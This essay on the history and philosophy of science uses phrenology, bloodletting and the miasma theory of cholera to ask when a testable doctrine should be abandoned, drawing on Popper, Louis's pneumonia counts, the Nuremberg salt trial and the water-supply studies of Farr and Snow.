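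According to Hamilton, who was hardly a neutral witness, some phrenologists answered that they would give up the organs above the eyes and keep the rest. Duhem's logic permits this, since evidence about the forehead doesn't contradict a claim about the back of the head. But the failure above the eyes is still a reason to distrust the phrenologists' method, and therefore the other claims they based on it.

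Hamilton was less fair when he complained that phrenology was "not discovered, but invented". Gall had written in a letter of 1798 that he had not yet found organs for *Scharfsinn* and *Tiefsinn*, sharpness and depth of mind, which German philosophers already recognised as faculties. Hamilton took this as a confession that Gall chose his faculties first and then looked for organs to match them. Popper would have seen nothing wrong with that, because a scientist may get an idea from anywhere if he then tests it. It is more troubling that Gall soon announced organs for both faculties, since he seems never to have considered what would count as failing to find one.

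The same goes for Hamilton's complaint that Gall kept redrawing his map. By Hamilton's account, a Göttingen professor named Meiners objected that a small organ on the surface might stick out only because a large one underneath was pushing it, and Gall then removed all the deep organs from his map. Hamilton thought this shabby, but it made the doctrine easier to test, because a phrenologist could no longer blame a misleading bump on a hidden organ below. Meiners's objection may also not have prompted all of the removals, since Eling and Finger report that Gall had already dropped several deep organs when he lectured in Berlin in 1805, at the start of his tour of the German states.

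### The part that survived

Some of phrenology's critics were wrong about the brain. In 1815 John Gordon reviewed Gall and Spurzheim's doctrines in the *Edinburgh Review* and called them "a piece of thorough quackery from beginning to end". *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* (Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi, 2018) quotes his objection to the idea of separate organs. Gordon wrote that there was unequivocal evidence that people had lost pieces of almost every region of the brain without the slightest effect on their intellect or inclinations.

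Flourens thought he had proved the same point by experiment, but he also had philosophical reasons for believing it. He dedicated his book against phrenology to the memory of Descartes, and argued that each of us is directly aware of being a single self, an awareness he considered "more powerful than all the philosophies together". But this awareness is not evidence about the brain, since a person who feels like a single self may still see with one part of the brain and speak with another.

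In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca linked a patient's loss of speech to damage in one part of the hemispheres. In 1874 the German physician Carl Wernicke identified a second language area, where damage leaves people able to speak but poorly able to understand. Both areas lie on the side of the brain, roughly around the ear, whereas later phrenologists had looked for the organ of language below the eye. So Gall was right that different parts of the hemispheres do different work, which Gordon and Flourens had denied, but the phrenologists' map was wrong.

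Neuroscientists still divide the mind into abilities and look for the parts of the brain involved in each, though their divisions differ from Gall's. Parker Jones and colleagues point out that some of his faculties have rough modern counterparts. Researchers have linked skill in arithmetic, for example, to activity in the angular gyrus. They have also found many relationships between brain structure and behavior. These relationships give some support to the idea that the size of a brain part can matter, but none to the claim that an examiner can judge that size through the skull.

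The idea that the brain has specialised parts is older than phrenology. The 1860 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s fairly sympathetic article *Phrenology* traces it to Galen. In the thirteenth century Albertus Magnus put judgement at the front of the head, imagination in the middle and memory at the back. Hamilton joked that earlier writers had placed memory at the back because people scratch there when they try to remember something, and that phrenologists had moved it to the forehead because people rub that instead.

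Phrenologists kept the idea alive while most physiologists followed Flourens. Young counts this among the developments that led to Fritsch and Hitzig's discovery. Their persistence is a good example of why Popper defended a certain amount of dogmatism. If every phrenologist had given in to Flourens in the 1820s, they would have abandoned a true claim because of experiments that could not have detected the organs.

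### Beef, lawyers and 5,724 heads

In 2018 Parker Jones and colleagues at Oxford tested phrenology with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They admitted to choosing their measures of character "in a spirit of *mirth*", but their statistical methods were serious. They used scans of 5,724 people aged between 45 and 78 from UK Biobank, a large medical research project whose volunteers had also answered questions about their lives and taken cognitive tests.

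A computer program traced the outer surface of each head and aligned the heads. The researchers ignored everything below the nose and calculated how sharply the surface curved at 40,962 points on each scalp, averaging each measurement over an area about half as wide as a fingertip.

They found measures for 23 of Gall's 27 faculties. They used a person's number of sexual partners to measure the sexual instinct, the number of vehicles in the household to measure the desire for property, and eating beef to measure the instinct to kill. They matched eleven other faculties with occupations, assuming, for example, that lawyers are combative and scientists are cunning.

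Too few volunteers had these occupations, so the researchers left the job-based measures out of their results. Their list of omissions has twelve entries rather than eleven because it also includes mechanical skill, apparently by mistake, since they had measured that by grip strength, not occupation. Either way, they reported results for only about half of the 23 faculties.

For each of these, they looked for places on the scalp where the curvature varied with the measure, after allowing for age and sex. By the usual statistical standard, a comparison has a one in twenty chance of seeming significant when there is no real effect. With 40,962 points, about 2,000 would seem significant by luck for every faculty, and many would lie next to each other and look like a bump. The researchers therefore set a much stricter standard, which allowed for the number of points and faculties, and no point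 met it.

To show how an uncorrected map can mislead, the researchers published the one for number of sexual partners. It seemed to show an effect in a patch on the forehead, which they named the "frontal horn", although phrenologists had put the sexual organ at the back of the head.

The researchers also tested whether the scalp's shape follows the brain's. They compared the scalp's curvature at each point with the amount of folded cortex beneath it and found almost no relationship. In a figure caption, they report that the strongest effects explained about .025 per cent of the variation, "leaving 97.5% unexplained". These numbers contradict each other, since .025 per cent would leave 99.975 per cent. Perhaps somebody wrote the proportion 0.025 as a percentage, in which case the right figure is 2.5 per cent. Even that would be far too little to infer the brain's shape from the scalp, and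 the strongest effects were around the face, where the researchers suspected measurement error.

This comparison is stronger evidence against phrenology than the failure to find the faculties. A phrenologist could fairly object that eating beef is a bad measure of destructiveness, since many gentle people eat it. If so, the study could have missed a real organ of Destructiveness. He could not make the same objection to the comparison of scalp and brain, because the researchers measured both directly. And if the scalp does not follow the brain, head reading fails for every faculty, however one measures character.

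Combe could still have objected to these findings. He claimed that the skull follows the brain in healthy people up to middle age, and the volunteers' average age was 62. The researchers also measured the total amount of folded cortex in each area, while phrenologists believed that individual folds press on the bone. But Hamilton had already found evidence against this belief. He noticed that small growths on the brain's surface, as large as some of the phrenologists' organs, can wear the bone above them as thin as paper from the inside while the outside of the skull stays perfectly smooth.

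The study was worth doing even though nobody expected phrenology to pass. Good food in childhood might both enlarge the skull and raise scores on intelligence tests, so head shape could have correlated with intelligence. Such a result would have been surprising, but it would not have shown that Gall was right about the brain's organs.

### Science until when?

If only a theory's logical form matters, as Popper wrote in 1974 and 1989, Gall's doctrine was scientific in 1796 and still is. It conflicts with possible observations of brains and skulls, and no experiment can change that. Flourens, Hamilton and the Oxford researchers could only help to show that it is false. Later phrenologists who appealed to undiscovered organs of unknown size had a different theory, which may have been unfalsifiable from the start.

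This answer is consistent and explains how anyone could test phrenology in 2018, but it gives no date by which a reasonable person should have stopped believing the doctrine.

Popper's rule of conduct, that a doctrine stops being scientific when its supporters refuse to accept refutation, gives different dates for different phrenologists. For Gall the most likely date is about 1825, when he dismissed Flourens's findings on the cerebellum. He was right to resist Flourens's conclusions about the hemispheres, so that dispute should not count against him. For Combe and his colleagues in Edinburgh, the date would be 1826 or soon after, once they had heard Hamilton's evidence and had time to check it. Those who gave up the organs above the eyes accepted at least one refutation, so their date might be a few years later.

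The rule works less well for people who never heard the evidence. A young man who learned head reading from a manual in 1850, and knew nothing of Hamilton, had not rejected the evidence, but he was still selling readings that anatomists had good reason to think worthless.

We can also judge phrenology by what people knew at the time, as Hansson's definition of pseudo-science requires. Gall does well by this standard. Brown (2019), in *Review of Franz Joseph Gall*, reports that Finger and Eling's biography presents his work as the most advanced scientific approach to the brain of its day. Head reading lost this standing gradually. Its claims about the forehead were hard to defend by 1845, when Hamilton published his work on the sinus in a medical journal. As late as 1860, the *Britannica* article described phrenology's claims to be an established science as "still sub judice", or undecided,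 although it called the placing of the sexual instinct very doubtful. After Wernicke's work in 1874, nobody who had kept up with brain research could honestly offer the phrenologists' map as reliable knowledge. By this standard, phrenology became a pseudo-science sometime between the 1840s and the 1870s.

None of these ways of judging supports Gordon's verdict that phrenology was quackery from the beginning. A defender of Gordon would have to say that a doctrine built on hand-picked cases was never science, whatever it claimed. That is a respectable standard, but it would also raise doubts about some of phrenology's opponents. Young calls Flourens's method only half experimental, because Flourens controlled what he cut but had no standard way of testing what an animal could still do.

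The best way to decide when people should have stopped trusting phrenology seems to be to judge by the evidence available at the time, not by the opinion of eminent scientists. In 1845 Flourens, the leading authority, was a permanent secretary of the French Academy of Sciences, which had turned Gall away in 1821. A student who asked him would have been told that the hemispheres have no specialised parts. If the student had asked for the evidence, he would have found that Flourens had cut through all the supposed organs at once, as Gall had said twenty years earlier, and that the question was still open.

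## Testable but untested: humours, bloodletting and the counting of patients

Physicians had about two thousand years to test bloodletting properly, while phrenologists had a few decades to test their doctrine. By Popper's logical criterion, the claim that bleeding helps patients was scientific even while nobody checked it. Many people would find that too generous to a profession that bled patients for centuries without comparing them with patients who were not bled. Whether the profession deserves blame depends on whether physicians were unable to make that comparison or unwilling to.

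### A feverish baker

Humoral physicians held that each of the four fluids had two qualities. Blood was hot and wet, yellow bile hot and dry, black bile cold and dry, and phlegm cold and wet. The right proportions varied from person to person and shifted with age, diet and season, with blood increasing in spring and phlegm in winter. People fell ill when one fluid became too plentiful or went bad. The physician could prescribe food and drink of the opposite quality, or remove the excess by bleeding, purging, vomiting or sweating.

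Suppose a baker of thirty falls ill in May with hot skin, a flushed face and a hard, fast pulse. His physician diagnoses too much blood and takes twelve ounces from his arm. The theory can account for whatever happens next:

- *He recovers.* The bleeding removed the excess.
- *He improves and then relapses.* Some of the excess remained, or a rich broth renewed it, and he needs another bleeding.
- *He dies.* The blood had already gone bad, or his family sent for help too late.
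- *He refuses the lancet, has a nosebleed and recovers.* Nature removed the excess for him.

Each explanation is reasonable on its own, and modern surgeons also lose patients who come to them too late. But nobody could measure how much of a humour a living person contained, or how much they ought to contain. The physician inferred the excess from the fever, and judged from the outcome whether he had removed it. Humoral medicine did make some precise predictions. Hippocratic writers expected many fevers to reach a turning point on particular days, which anyone at the bedside could count. But its account of why a given patient lived or died was very hard to make precise.

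The claim about treatment, that men with a particular fever recover more often if a physician bleeds them, is much easier to test because it does not involve humours. Testing it requires a group of bled patients, a similar group of unbled ones, and a count of the deaths in each.

### New reasons for an old treatment

The claim about treatment did not depend on the humours, so physicians could keep it when they gave up the humours. In the early nineteenth century, the Paris physician François Broussais taught that all fevers come from inflamed organs, and he drew blood by placing leeches on the skin over the inflamed organ. Alfredo Morabia reports in the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy* (2004) that France imported 42 million leeches in 1833.

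British physicians had other reasons for bleeding. In 1835 Hall, in *Researches Principally Relative to the Morbid and Curative Effects of Loss of Blood*, based a rule for bleeding on how well patients with different diseases tolerated it. A year later a long review in a British journal, headed *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, explained that an inflamed lung can aerate less blood than a healthy one, so a patient breathes more easily with less blood in circulation. The reviewers had seen people with heart disease, gasping and swollen in the face, lie down comfortably soon after a full bleeding. They thought this quick relief was why physicians in every age and country had bled patients for diseases of the chest.

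Even older physicians may have been less concerned with quantities of humours than textbooks suggest. The American Society of Hirudotherapy (2026), which promotes the medical use of leeches, summarises a 2024 article by Drakman and colleagues arguing that bleeding was mainly meant to get the body's fluids flowing regularly again. On this account, physicians gave up bleeding when they began to see it as a loss of blood, before anyone had established germ theory.

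Deutsch would find the succession of reasons for bleeding suspicious. If excess humours, inflamed organs and overloaded lungs can all justify the same treatment, the explanation is easy to vary and does little to support bleeding. This is a fair reason for doubt, but it does not show that bleeding failed, because a treatment can work even when every explanation of it is wrong.

Single cases could not show whether bloodletting worked, either. Hektoen International (2021) recounts that in 1799 George Washington's three physicians took an estimated five to seven pints of blood in sixteen hours for a fever and an infected throat. He died the next night. The treatment caused a fierce argument, but he was already dangerously ill, and nobody could say what would have happened without the bleeding.

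### Seventy-eight cases of pneumonia

Pierre-Charles-Alexandre Louis, a physician who doubted Broussais's theory, spent years in the 1820s recording cases and dissecting the dead in Paris hospitals. He published a paper on bloodletting in 1828 and expanded it into a book in 1835. He wanted physicians to count instead of using words such as "frequent", which might mean twenty times in a hundred or eighty.

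For pneumonia he chose 78 patients who had been in perfect health when the disease began, 28 of whom died. Every patient was bled at some point, so he could not compare bleeding with no bleeding. He instead asked whether early bleeding helped, and grouped the patients by the day they were first bled.

| First bleeding | Patients | Deaths | Average illness of survivors | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
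| Days 1 to 4 | 41 | 18 (44%) | 17 days | 41 |
| Days 5 to 9 | 36 | 9 (25%) | 20 days | 38 |

One patient who died is in neither group. Elsewhere in the book, Louis gave the first average as seventeen and a half days.

Survivors bled early recovered about three days sooner than those bled late, but a much larger share of the early group died. Louis called this result "startling and apparently absurd" and looked for an explanation other than the bleeding. The patients who died averaged 51 years old in the early group and 43 in the late group. The early group as a whole also had nearly twice as many people over fifty. Louis thought age might have greatly influenced the deaths, and the British reviewers agreed, having always found pneumonia very dangerous in the old.

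Louis also checked whether the late patients had been less ill, and found no difference in their symptoms. Some of them had eaten unwisely before treatment, which made early bleeding look better than it was. But grouping patients by the day they were first bled also distorts his comparison in two ways. A man first bled on the ninth day has been ill for at least nine days, while a man bled on the first day may be well by the sixth, so the late group would take longer to recover even if bleeding did nothing. And a patient who died on the third day could only have been in the early group. The grouping may therefore partly explain both the three days gained and the extra deaths.

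The numbers were small as well. Morabia's reanalysis found that a gap this large would turn up about seven times in a hundred even if the timing of the bleeding made no difference (p = 0.07). Louis's figures are therefore weak evidence that early bleeding killed people, but better evidence against the belief that prompt bleeding could halt pneumonia.

Louis could also explain how that belief arose. A young man came into hospital within a day of falling ill, breathless and in pain, and was bled of 25 ounces, until he fainted. The next morning his pulse had slowed and his face looked natural, and many of those present thought his pneumonia was cured. Yet his sputum was still rust-coloured, and the sounds in his chest showed that the inflammation had spread. It kept spreading until the fifth day, and he began to recover on the ninth or tenth. Physicians who watched only his face and pulse would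 have concluded that bloodletting had cured him.

A second series of 29 patients, with larger and fewer bleedings, gave a similar result. Four died, and survivors bled early again recovered about three days sooner than those bled late. Louis concluded that the usefulness of bleeding had "narrow limits", but he thought physicians should still bleed for severe inflammation of an important organ. He preferred the lancet to leeches, though he offered no figures to support this.

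### Patients who kept their blood

James Jackson, a Boston physician, compared Louis's results with 34 cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital, recorded before Louis's book appeared. An 1837 review, headed *Researches on the Effects of Bloodletting in Some Inflammatory Diseases*, gives his figures. The 29 bled patients began to recover after 13 days on average, and the five others, one of whom had a few leeches, after 14.6 days. Five patients are too few to show much, and their disease had been milder.

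Jackson noticed that the day of admission seemed to matter more than the bleeding. Patients who entered hospital in the first four days of illness recovered after eleven and a half days on average, and those who entered on the fifth or sixth after nearly fifteen. The reviewers credited the hospital's rest, warmth and strict diet, and said they would choose these over any drug or bleeding if they fell ill themselves. They may have been right, but timing biases this comparison too, since nobody admitted on the sixth day could have recovered on the fifth.

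A count of patients proves little without a comparison, as two later physicians' results show. The 1853 notice *Of Bloodletting in Pneumonia* reports that Dietl, in Vienna, treated 750 patients between 1847 and 1850 without bleeding any of them. Sixty-nine died, or 9 per cent, compared with Louis's 36 per cent. But in Paris in 1834, Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, a follower of Broussais, bled his pneumonia patients four or five times each and applied leeches by the dozen. According to the 1835 instalment of *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals*, he lost two out of 26, or 8 per cent. At Dietl's rate, he would have expected to lose two or three.

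An admirer of either man could have cited his figures as proof that his treatment worked. The patients came from different cities and years, and no one had matched them for age or severity of illness. But Dietl's results do show that most patients in his hospital survived pneumonia without bleeding, which makes a long list of recoveries after bleeding much weaker evidence for the treatment.

### The patient in the bed

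Many physicians objected to counting patients at all. The physician Pierre Cabanis argued in 1788 that "each science has its own kind of proofs" (Murphy 1981, *Medical Knowledge and Statistical Methods in Early Nineteenth-Century France*). He thought a good doctor judged a remedy by a trained instinct that no calculation could replace.

The argument reached its height in debates at two Paris academies, which Ulrich Tröhler (2020) describes in a history written for the James Lind Library. In 1835 a committee of the Academy of Sciences considered a statistical comparison of two treatments for bladder stones. Its spokesman, François Double, complained that statistics begins by ignoring the individual and treats a man as a fraction of the species. Two years later, at the Academy of Medicine, Benigno Risueño d'Amador of Montpellier spoke against Louis over seven sessions. He asked what would become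 of the minority if doctors gave everyone the treatment that suited the majority. He also said that patients wanted certainty and that counting would turn medicine into a lottery.

Louis had already answered the point about individuals in his 1835 book, *Recherches sur les effets de la saignée dans quelques maladies inflammatoires*. He wrote that the difficulty of finding similar cases affects every method of judging a treatment, and that doctors have to count because nobody can assess a single case exactly. He imagined an epidemic in which five hundred patients, "taken indiscriminately", receive one treatment and five hundred receive another. With so many people, he argued, the differences between individuals would balance out, and a higher death rate in one group would show that its treatment was worse.

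His reply seems right on the main issue. A doctor who decides by instinct to bleed a particular woman is also relying on other patients, the ones he remembers. D'Amador's minority is a real problem, because a treatment can help young labourers and harm old women without changing the average result. Doctors can discover this by counting the two groups separately, as Louis began to do with age.

Louis was too confident that differences between patients balance out. In large groups they do so only if no sort of patient is more likely to get one treatment than another, and in his own study the early group had a disproportionate share of older patients. Morabia points out that Louis's argument depends on random allocation, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Louis came close to asking for this when he used the word "indiscriminately".

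Neither side in the academies discussed how far chance might have skewed Louis's death rates, according to another article in the James Lind Library. Jules Gavarret, a physician who had studied under the mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson, published a method for estimating this in 1840, using Louis's data.

Reactions outside Paris varied. An American writer in *Medical and Physiological Commentaries* called Louis a dogmatist and his "scheme of counting" immeasurably overrated. An 1838 British review, *Memoirs of the Medical Society of Observation, of Paris*, valued counting in some branches of medicine but opposed its "inconsiderate extension" to practice. The reviewers of Jackson's figures reported that colleagues most often asked what the point of counting was, and whether anything could be better than publishing all of one's cases. The reviewers replied that hardly anybody read the cases.

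### A hundred bottles of snow water

While the French argued about averages, some citizens of Nuremberg ran a better-designed trial than any in Louis's book. It tested homeopathy, which treats illness with extremely diluted substances. Michael Stolberg recounts in *Inventing the randomized double blind trial* (James Lind Library, 2006) that the city's chief health official, Friedrich Wilhelm von Hoven, attacked homeopathy as useless in 1834. The homeopath Johann Jacob Reuter challenged him to take some diluted salt himself, and put the odds at ten to one that he would feel something extraordinary.

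Reuter's opponents invited the public to a tavern in 1835, and more than 120 people came. Two pharmacists dissolved a grain of salt in a hundred drops of distilled snow water and diluted the solution 29 more times, each time at one part to a hundred. By about the eleventh step, a drop would probably have contained none of the original salt. The pharmacists had bathed, taken two days off work and bought new scales so that nobody could blame stray drugs for the result.

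The newspaper editor George Löhner organised the vials. According to his later report, *Die Homoöopathischen Kochsalzversuche zu Nürnberg*, he numbered a hundred of them, mixed them up and put fifty on each of two tables. The vials on one table were filled with the salt dilution and those on the other with plain snow water. He listed which numbers held which, sealed the list and gave it to a committee. Helpers mixed the filled vials again, and the committee handed them out, recorded who got which number on a second list and sealed that list too. Neither the people drinking nor those handing out the vials knew what was in them.

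Three weeks later, 50 of the 54 people who had taken vials reported back. Eight had felt something unusual. The committee opened the lists and found that five of the eight had drunk the dilution and three had drunk water. If about half of the fifty had drunk the dilution, then by Reuter's odds about 23 people should have felt something. A split of five to three or better in favour of the dilution would happen by chance more than one time in three.

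The main weakness, as Stolberg points out, is that most of the participants seem to have opposed homeopathy, and anyone who wanted to embarrass Reuter could say he had felt nothing, whatever he had drunk. The trial also used healthy people, so it did not test whether homeopathy cured the sick. It was strong evidence against Reuter's boast but not a severe test of homeopathy as a whole. The organisers seem to have known this, since they called on homeopaths to repeat the experiment with other dilutions and publish the results.

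A physician could not have hidden a bleeding from his patient, but a trial that counted deaths did not require it. Concealment matters most when people report sensations, which they can imagine. The trial did need mixed-up numbers like those used at Nuremberg. A hospital could have drawn a number for each new pneumonia patient to decide whether to bleed him at once or wait several days. Paris physicians were already doing both, so nobody would have had to give up a treatment he thought essential.

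### Could not or would not

Before the nineteenth century, physicians lacked a plan for a trial, and many also regarded fever as a disease in itself, so a count of fever patients would have mixed pneumonia with typhoid and infected wounds. Louis could identify pneumonia by using the stethoscope and looking for the typical sputum, and he had learned from many dissections what the signs meant. Morabia notes that 43 modern chest physicians who were shown Louis's description of a case all agreed with his diagnosis. Louis also had big hospitals. The reviewers of 1836 doubted that a doctor travelling between patients in town or country could collect comparable cases, and remarked that what a doctor had learned was usually lost when he died.

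Rival accounts of science differ on how to judge the long period without testing. Popper's rules require people to look for severe tests, so physicians fell short of them even if they never dodged a refutation. Kuhn would compare the physicians with astrologers, who had plenty of failures but no way to learn from them. Lakatos would object that bleeding's defenders changed their theories for centuries without predicting much that was new. Norton would say that physicians had poor evidence and should have been less sure of themselves, whatever their reasons for not testing. Hansson's list of signs of pseudoscience includes failing to test a theory *although one could*. Hansson's condition that a test was possible seems the fairest standard, but applying it requires finding out what people could have done at the time.

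Some doctors could have done more to test their treatments. In the 1720s James Jurin, secretary of the Royal Society in London, collected reports on smallpox inoculation and found that it killed about one person in fifty, while smallpox caught naturally killed one in seven or eight. After the battle of Fontenoy in 1745, the French army surgeon Faure delayed amputation for ten wounded men to see whether waiting was safer. All ten lived, though he may have picked men strong enough to wait. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1812 that one should try each treatment on the same number of patients in the same circumstances.

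By 1830, then, a lack of method no longer excused the profession as a whole for not testing bloodletting. Individual physicians were not necessarily unwilling to test it. Bouillaud, who bled as heavily as anyone, published his patients' deaths along with their recoveries and supported the use of numbers in the debate of 1837, but he had no comparison group. Others sincerely believed that a patient with pneumonia would die without bleeding, and thought it wrong to withhold it. That belief made a trial harder to run, even though it was the one that most needed testing.

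A practicable test that believers turned down would be better evidence of unwillingness. The Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont, who opposed bleeding, proposed a test in a book published in 1648. He wanted to take several hundred poor people with fevers, divide them by lot, treat half without bleeding while his opponents bled the rest, and count the funerals. Nobody is known to have accepted. A historian would still need to show that physicians who practised bleeding knew of the challenge and had the patients and money to meet it before calling this unwillingness.

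People can also agree to a test and then fail to report the result. The James Lind Library describes a blind trial of homeopathy from about 1880, in which 47 physicians asked for a pair of vials, one real and one sham, to try on patients. Only one sent in an answer. The records don't explain why. The other 46 may have been busy, or they may have got results they did not want to publish.

D'Amador's position is easier to judge. He said that a doctor could never judge the usefulness of his art by large numbers, so even a larger count would not have answered his objection. He wanted doctors to reason from the similarities among cases instead. But a doctor who remembers that similar patients recovered after bleeding still does not know whether they would have recovered without it. Comparing patients who were bled with patients who were not could have tested the treatment d'Amador was defending,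 but he rejected that kind of comparison.

American doctors were still arguing about bleeding when the *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Buffalo Medical Association* appeared. One defender of the treatment denied that pneumonia generally gets better by itself. He said that nearly a fifth of cases spread to both lungs, and that critics could not infer much from the milder ones. This was a factual claim that more cases could have shown to be wrong. Another contributor asked whether his colleague's patients had recovered because of the bleeding or because the disease had run its course. He called this question "more easily discussed than answered", and then reported on six patients who had not been bled.

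## Can a false theory pass its tests? Miasma and cholera

In 1852 the statistician William Farr published a formula linking cholera deaths to height above the Thames. It fitted the London figures closely, and Liverpool's medical officer soon found the same pattern there. Farr thought it held because poisonous vapours were thickest over low ground, but cholera spreads mainly through water and food contaminated with sewage. Forty years later the Munich hygienist Max von Pettenkofer drank a culture of cholera bacteria and suffered only diarrhoea, even though those bacteria cause cholera.

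A false theory had passed a test while a true one had apparently failed. Popper did not think that passing tests shows that a theory is true, or even probable. But he and Lakatos both wanted scientists to use test results to choose between theories, which makes little sense unless the results are a fairly reliable sign of which theory is closer to the truth.

### Bad air with a poison in it

By the 1840s many British doctors no longer held the simple form of miasma theory, in which corrupted air by itself makes people ill. Farr, who ran the statistical department of the government office that registered births and deaths, believed that each epidemic disease had its own poison, and he called the cholera poison "cholerine". Eyler (2001), in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, traces this idea to the chemist Justus Liebig's account of fermentation. Yeast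 multiplies as it turns sugar into alcohol, and Farr thought cholerine multiplied in the blood in a similar way. He believed it was organic but not alive, and that people mostly breathed it in.

Farr's view therefore combined bad air with a specific poison. In his 1852 report on the epidemic of 1848–49, extracts of which appear in the General Register Office's *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation*, he left open whether cholerine multiplied only inside people or also in filth outside them, and whether it travelled through air, water or touch. This made the theory flexible, but it still had consequences that Farr could check.

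The miasma theory implied that cholera should be worst on low, damp, dirty ground, especially around tidal rivers. Eighty per cent of the cholera deaths in 1849 occurred in 137 of the country's 623 registration districts, and those 137 districts held 40 per cent of the population. Coastal districts had on average three times the death rate of inland ones.

Cholera should also be worst in warm weather, when more vapour rises from foul water. An astronomer at Greenwich estimated that about four million gallons a day evaporated from the Thames in London. Weekly cholera deaths in the city rose from 9 at the beginning of June to 2,026 in early September. In the last week of November, when the river was at 38 degrees Fahrenheit, only one person died of it. But Farr recorded 94 deaths in one week of January, when the river was at 37 degrees.

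Finally, draining and cleaning a place should make it healthier. Farr's best example was malaria, Italian for "bad air", on the marshy coast of Tuscany. The engineer Ximenes drained the plain at Massa through an underground canal, and the malaria disappeared. It came back when the canal was blocked, and disappeared again when the water could run off. Few nineteenth-century theories of disease passed such a clear test, but the explanation was wrong, because malaria is carried by mosquitoes, which breed in standing water.

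Acting on the theory could also be dangerous. During the 1849 epidemic, London's sewer authorities flushed filth from the drains into the Thames. This was sensible if the smell in the streets was killing people, but many Londoners drank from the river.

### Farr's law

Farr arranged London's 38 districts by their average height above the high-water mark of the Thames. He found that the death rates followed a simple rule:

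C = C′ × (e′ + 13) / (e + 13)

Here C is the number of deaths per 10,000 people at a height of e feet, and C′ is the number at another height, e′. At 90 feet, 22 people in 10,000 had died. Putting those figures into the rule gives C = 2,266 / (e + 13), which lets us calculate the rate at any other height from the height alone. Farr suggested that if Londoners lived on average 13 feet above the ground, counting upstairs rooms, then deaths were inversely proportional to the height at which people lived.

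| Height in feet | Deaths per 10,000 by the formula | Deaths per 10,000 observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 177 |
| 10 | 99 | 102 |
| 30 | 53 | 65 |
| 50 | 36 | 34 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 350 | 6 | 7 |

(Farr printed 34 as the calculated figure for 50 feet, apparently by mistake, since his formula gives 36.)

The fit is a little less impressive than it looks. Farr worked out the 13 from the observed rates at 0 and 90 feet, so those two rows were bound to agree, and he had seen the other six before he chose the form of the equation. William Duncan, Liverpool's medical officer, made a more independent check. He grouped the city's districts by height in the same way and reported that they followed Farr's law too.

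Farr also considered crowding and poverty as explanations. Crowding seemed to matter little, since the denser half of the districts had five times as many people to the acre as the other half but only a sixth more deaths. Poverty did not explain the pattern either. Among ten districts less than ten feet above the river, the richer five lost 151 people in 10,000 and the poorer five lost 122.

He also looked at drinking water, and his figures show why a law linking cholera deaths to elevation could hold even though elevation did not cause the deaths.

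| Source of water | Districts | Average height in feet | Deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thames at Kew and Hammersmith, upstream | 6 | 105 | 15 |
| New River, Lea and Ravensbourne | 20 | 42 | 48 |
| Thames between Battersea and Waterloo Bridge | 12 | 5 | 123 |

The lowest districts mostly drank from the dirtiest stretch of the river. Farr still had good reason to think height mattered in its own right, because the lower districts had higher death rates in each of the three groups. Among the twelve districts that drank the worst water, the lower half lost 168 people in 10,000 and the higher half lost 77.

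This was the right kind of comparison, but it did not hold water quality constant. Sewage drains downhill, so wells and ditches on low ground tend to be fouler even where the piped supply is the same. In Rotherhithe, which had the highest death rate in London, some people drank from ditches and wells into which cesspools leaked. Bingham, Verlander and Cheal (2004), in *John Snow, William Farr and the 1849 outbreak of cholera*, reanalysed Farr's figures with modern statistics and found that height, water supply and poverty each had an independent effect, with that of water arguably the largest.

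The deaths in Westminster could have made Farr doubt his law. The district lay between two and four feet above high water, where his formula gives more than 130 deaths per 10,000 people, but only 68 per 10,000 died. It was also the only one of the nine lowest districts supplied by the Chelsea company, which filtered its water. Farr noted both the low death rate and the water supply, but he kept his law.

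### Next door, with different water

The London doctor John Snow based his theory of cholera on its symptoms. Most epidemic diseases begin with fever, which doctors took as a sign of poison in the blood, but cholera begins in the gut, with vomiting and diarrhoea. Snow inferred that patients had swallowed the poison, that it multiplied in the gut, and that it left the body in vomit and faeces. He reasoned that people could then pick it up from soiled linen or unwashed hands, and that a whole town could catch cholera if sewage reached the drinking water.

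Snow could test this in south London, where two companies, the Southwark and Vauxhall and the Lambeth, had competed for customers street by street, and neighbours often had different suppliers. In 1849 both companies drew water from the Thames in central London. By the next epidemics, in 1853 and 1854, the Lambeth company had moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the city's sewage. In *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera*, Snow (1855) wrote that this had divided some 300,000 people into two groups "without their choice, and, in most cases, without their knowledge".

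The comparison was strong because neighbours breathed the same street air and lived at the same height above the river. If poison in the outdoor air was killing them, it should have made no difference which company supplied their water.

Snow got the addresses of the dead from Farr's office and went from house to house asking who supplied the water. Many tenants did not know, so he took samples home and added silver nitrate, which reacts with salt to form silver chloride. That summer the tide was carrying sea salt up to the Southwark company's intake but not as far as the Lambeth company's intake at Thames Ditton. A gallon of Southwark water yielded 91 grains of silver chloride, and a gallon of Lambeth water about two.

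| Supply, first seven weeks of the 1854 epidemic | Houses | Deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37 |
| Rest of London | 256,423 | 1,422 | 59 |

(Snow's own totals give about 55 for the rest of London, not 59.)

These figures, Snow's most famous, cover all of the two companies' customers, including those in districts that only one company served. They do not come from the comparison of neighbours, since Snow did not know how many houses each company supplied in the mixed streets. The physician Edmund Parkes noticed this when he reviewed the book, and objected that the companies' whole territories differed in elevation, income and housing.

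Parkes was right about the table, but Snow's book contains enough information to answer him. In the sixteen sub-districts that both companies served, Snow traced 525 deaths to houses with Southwark water and 94 to houses with Lambeth water. The Lambeth company supplied nearly 174,000 people, at most 19,000 of them outside these sub-districts, so it must have supplied at least half of the roughly 301,000 people living there. Yet its customers there had fewer than a fifth as many deaths as the Southwark company's. The two companies' customers may still have clustered in different streets, but it would take a great deal of clustering to produce such a gap.

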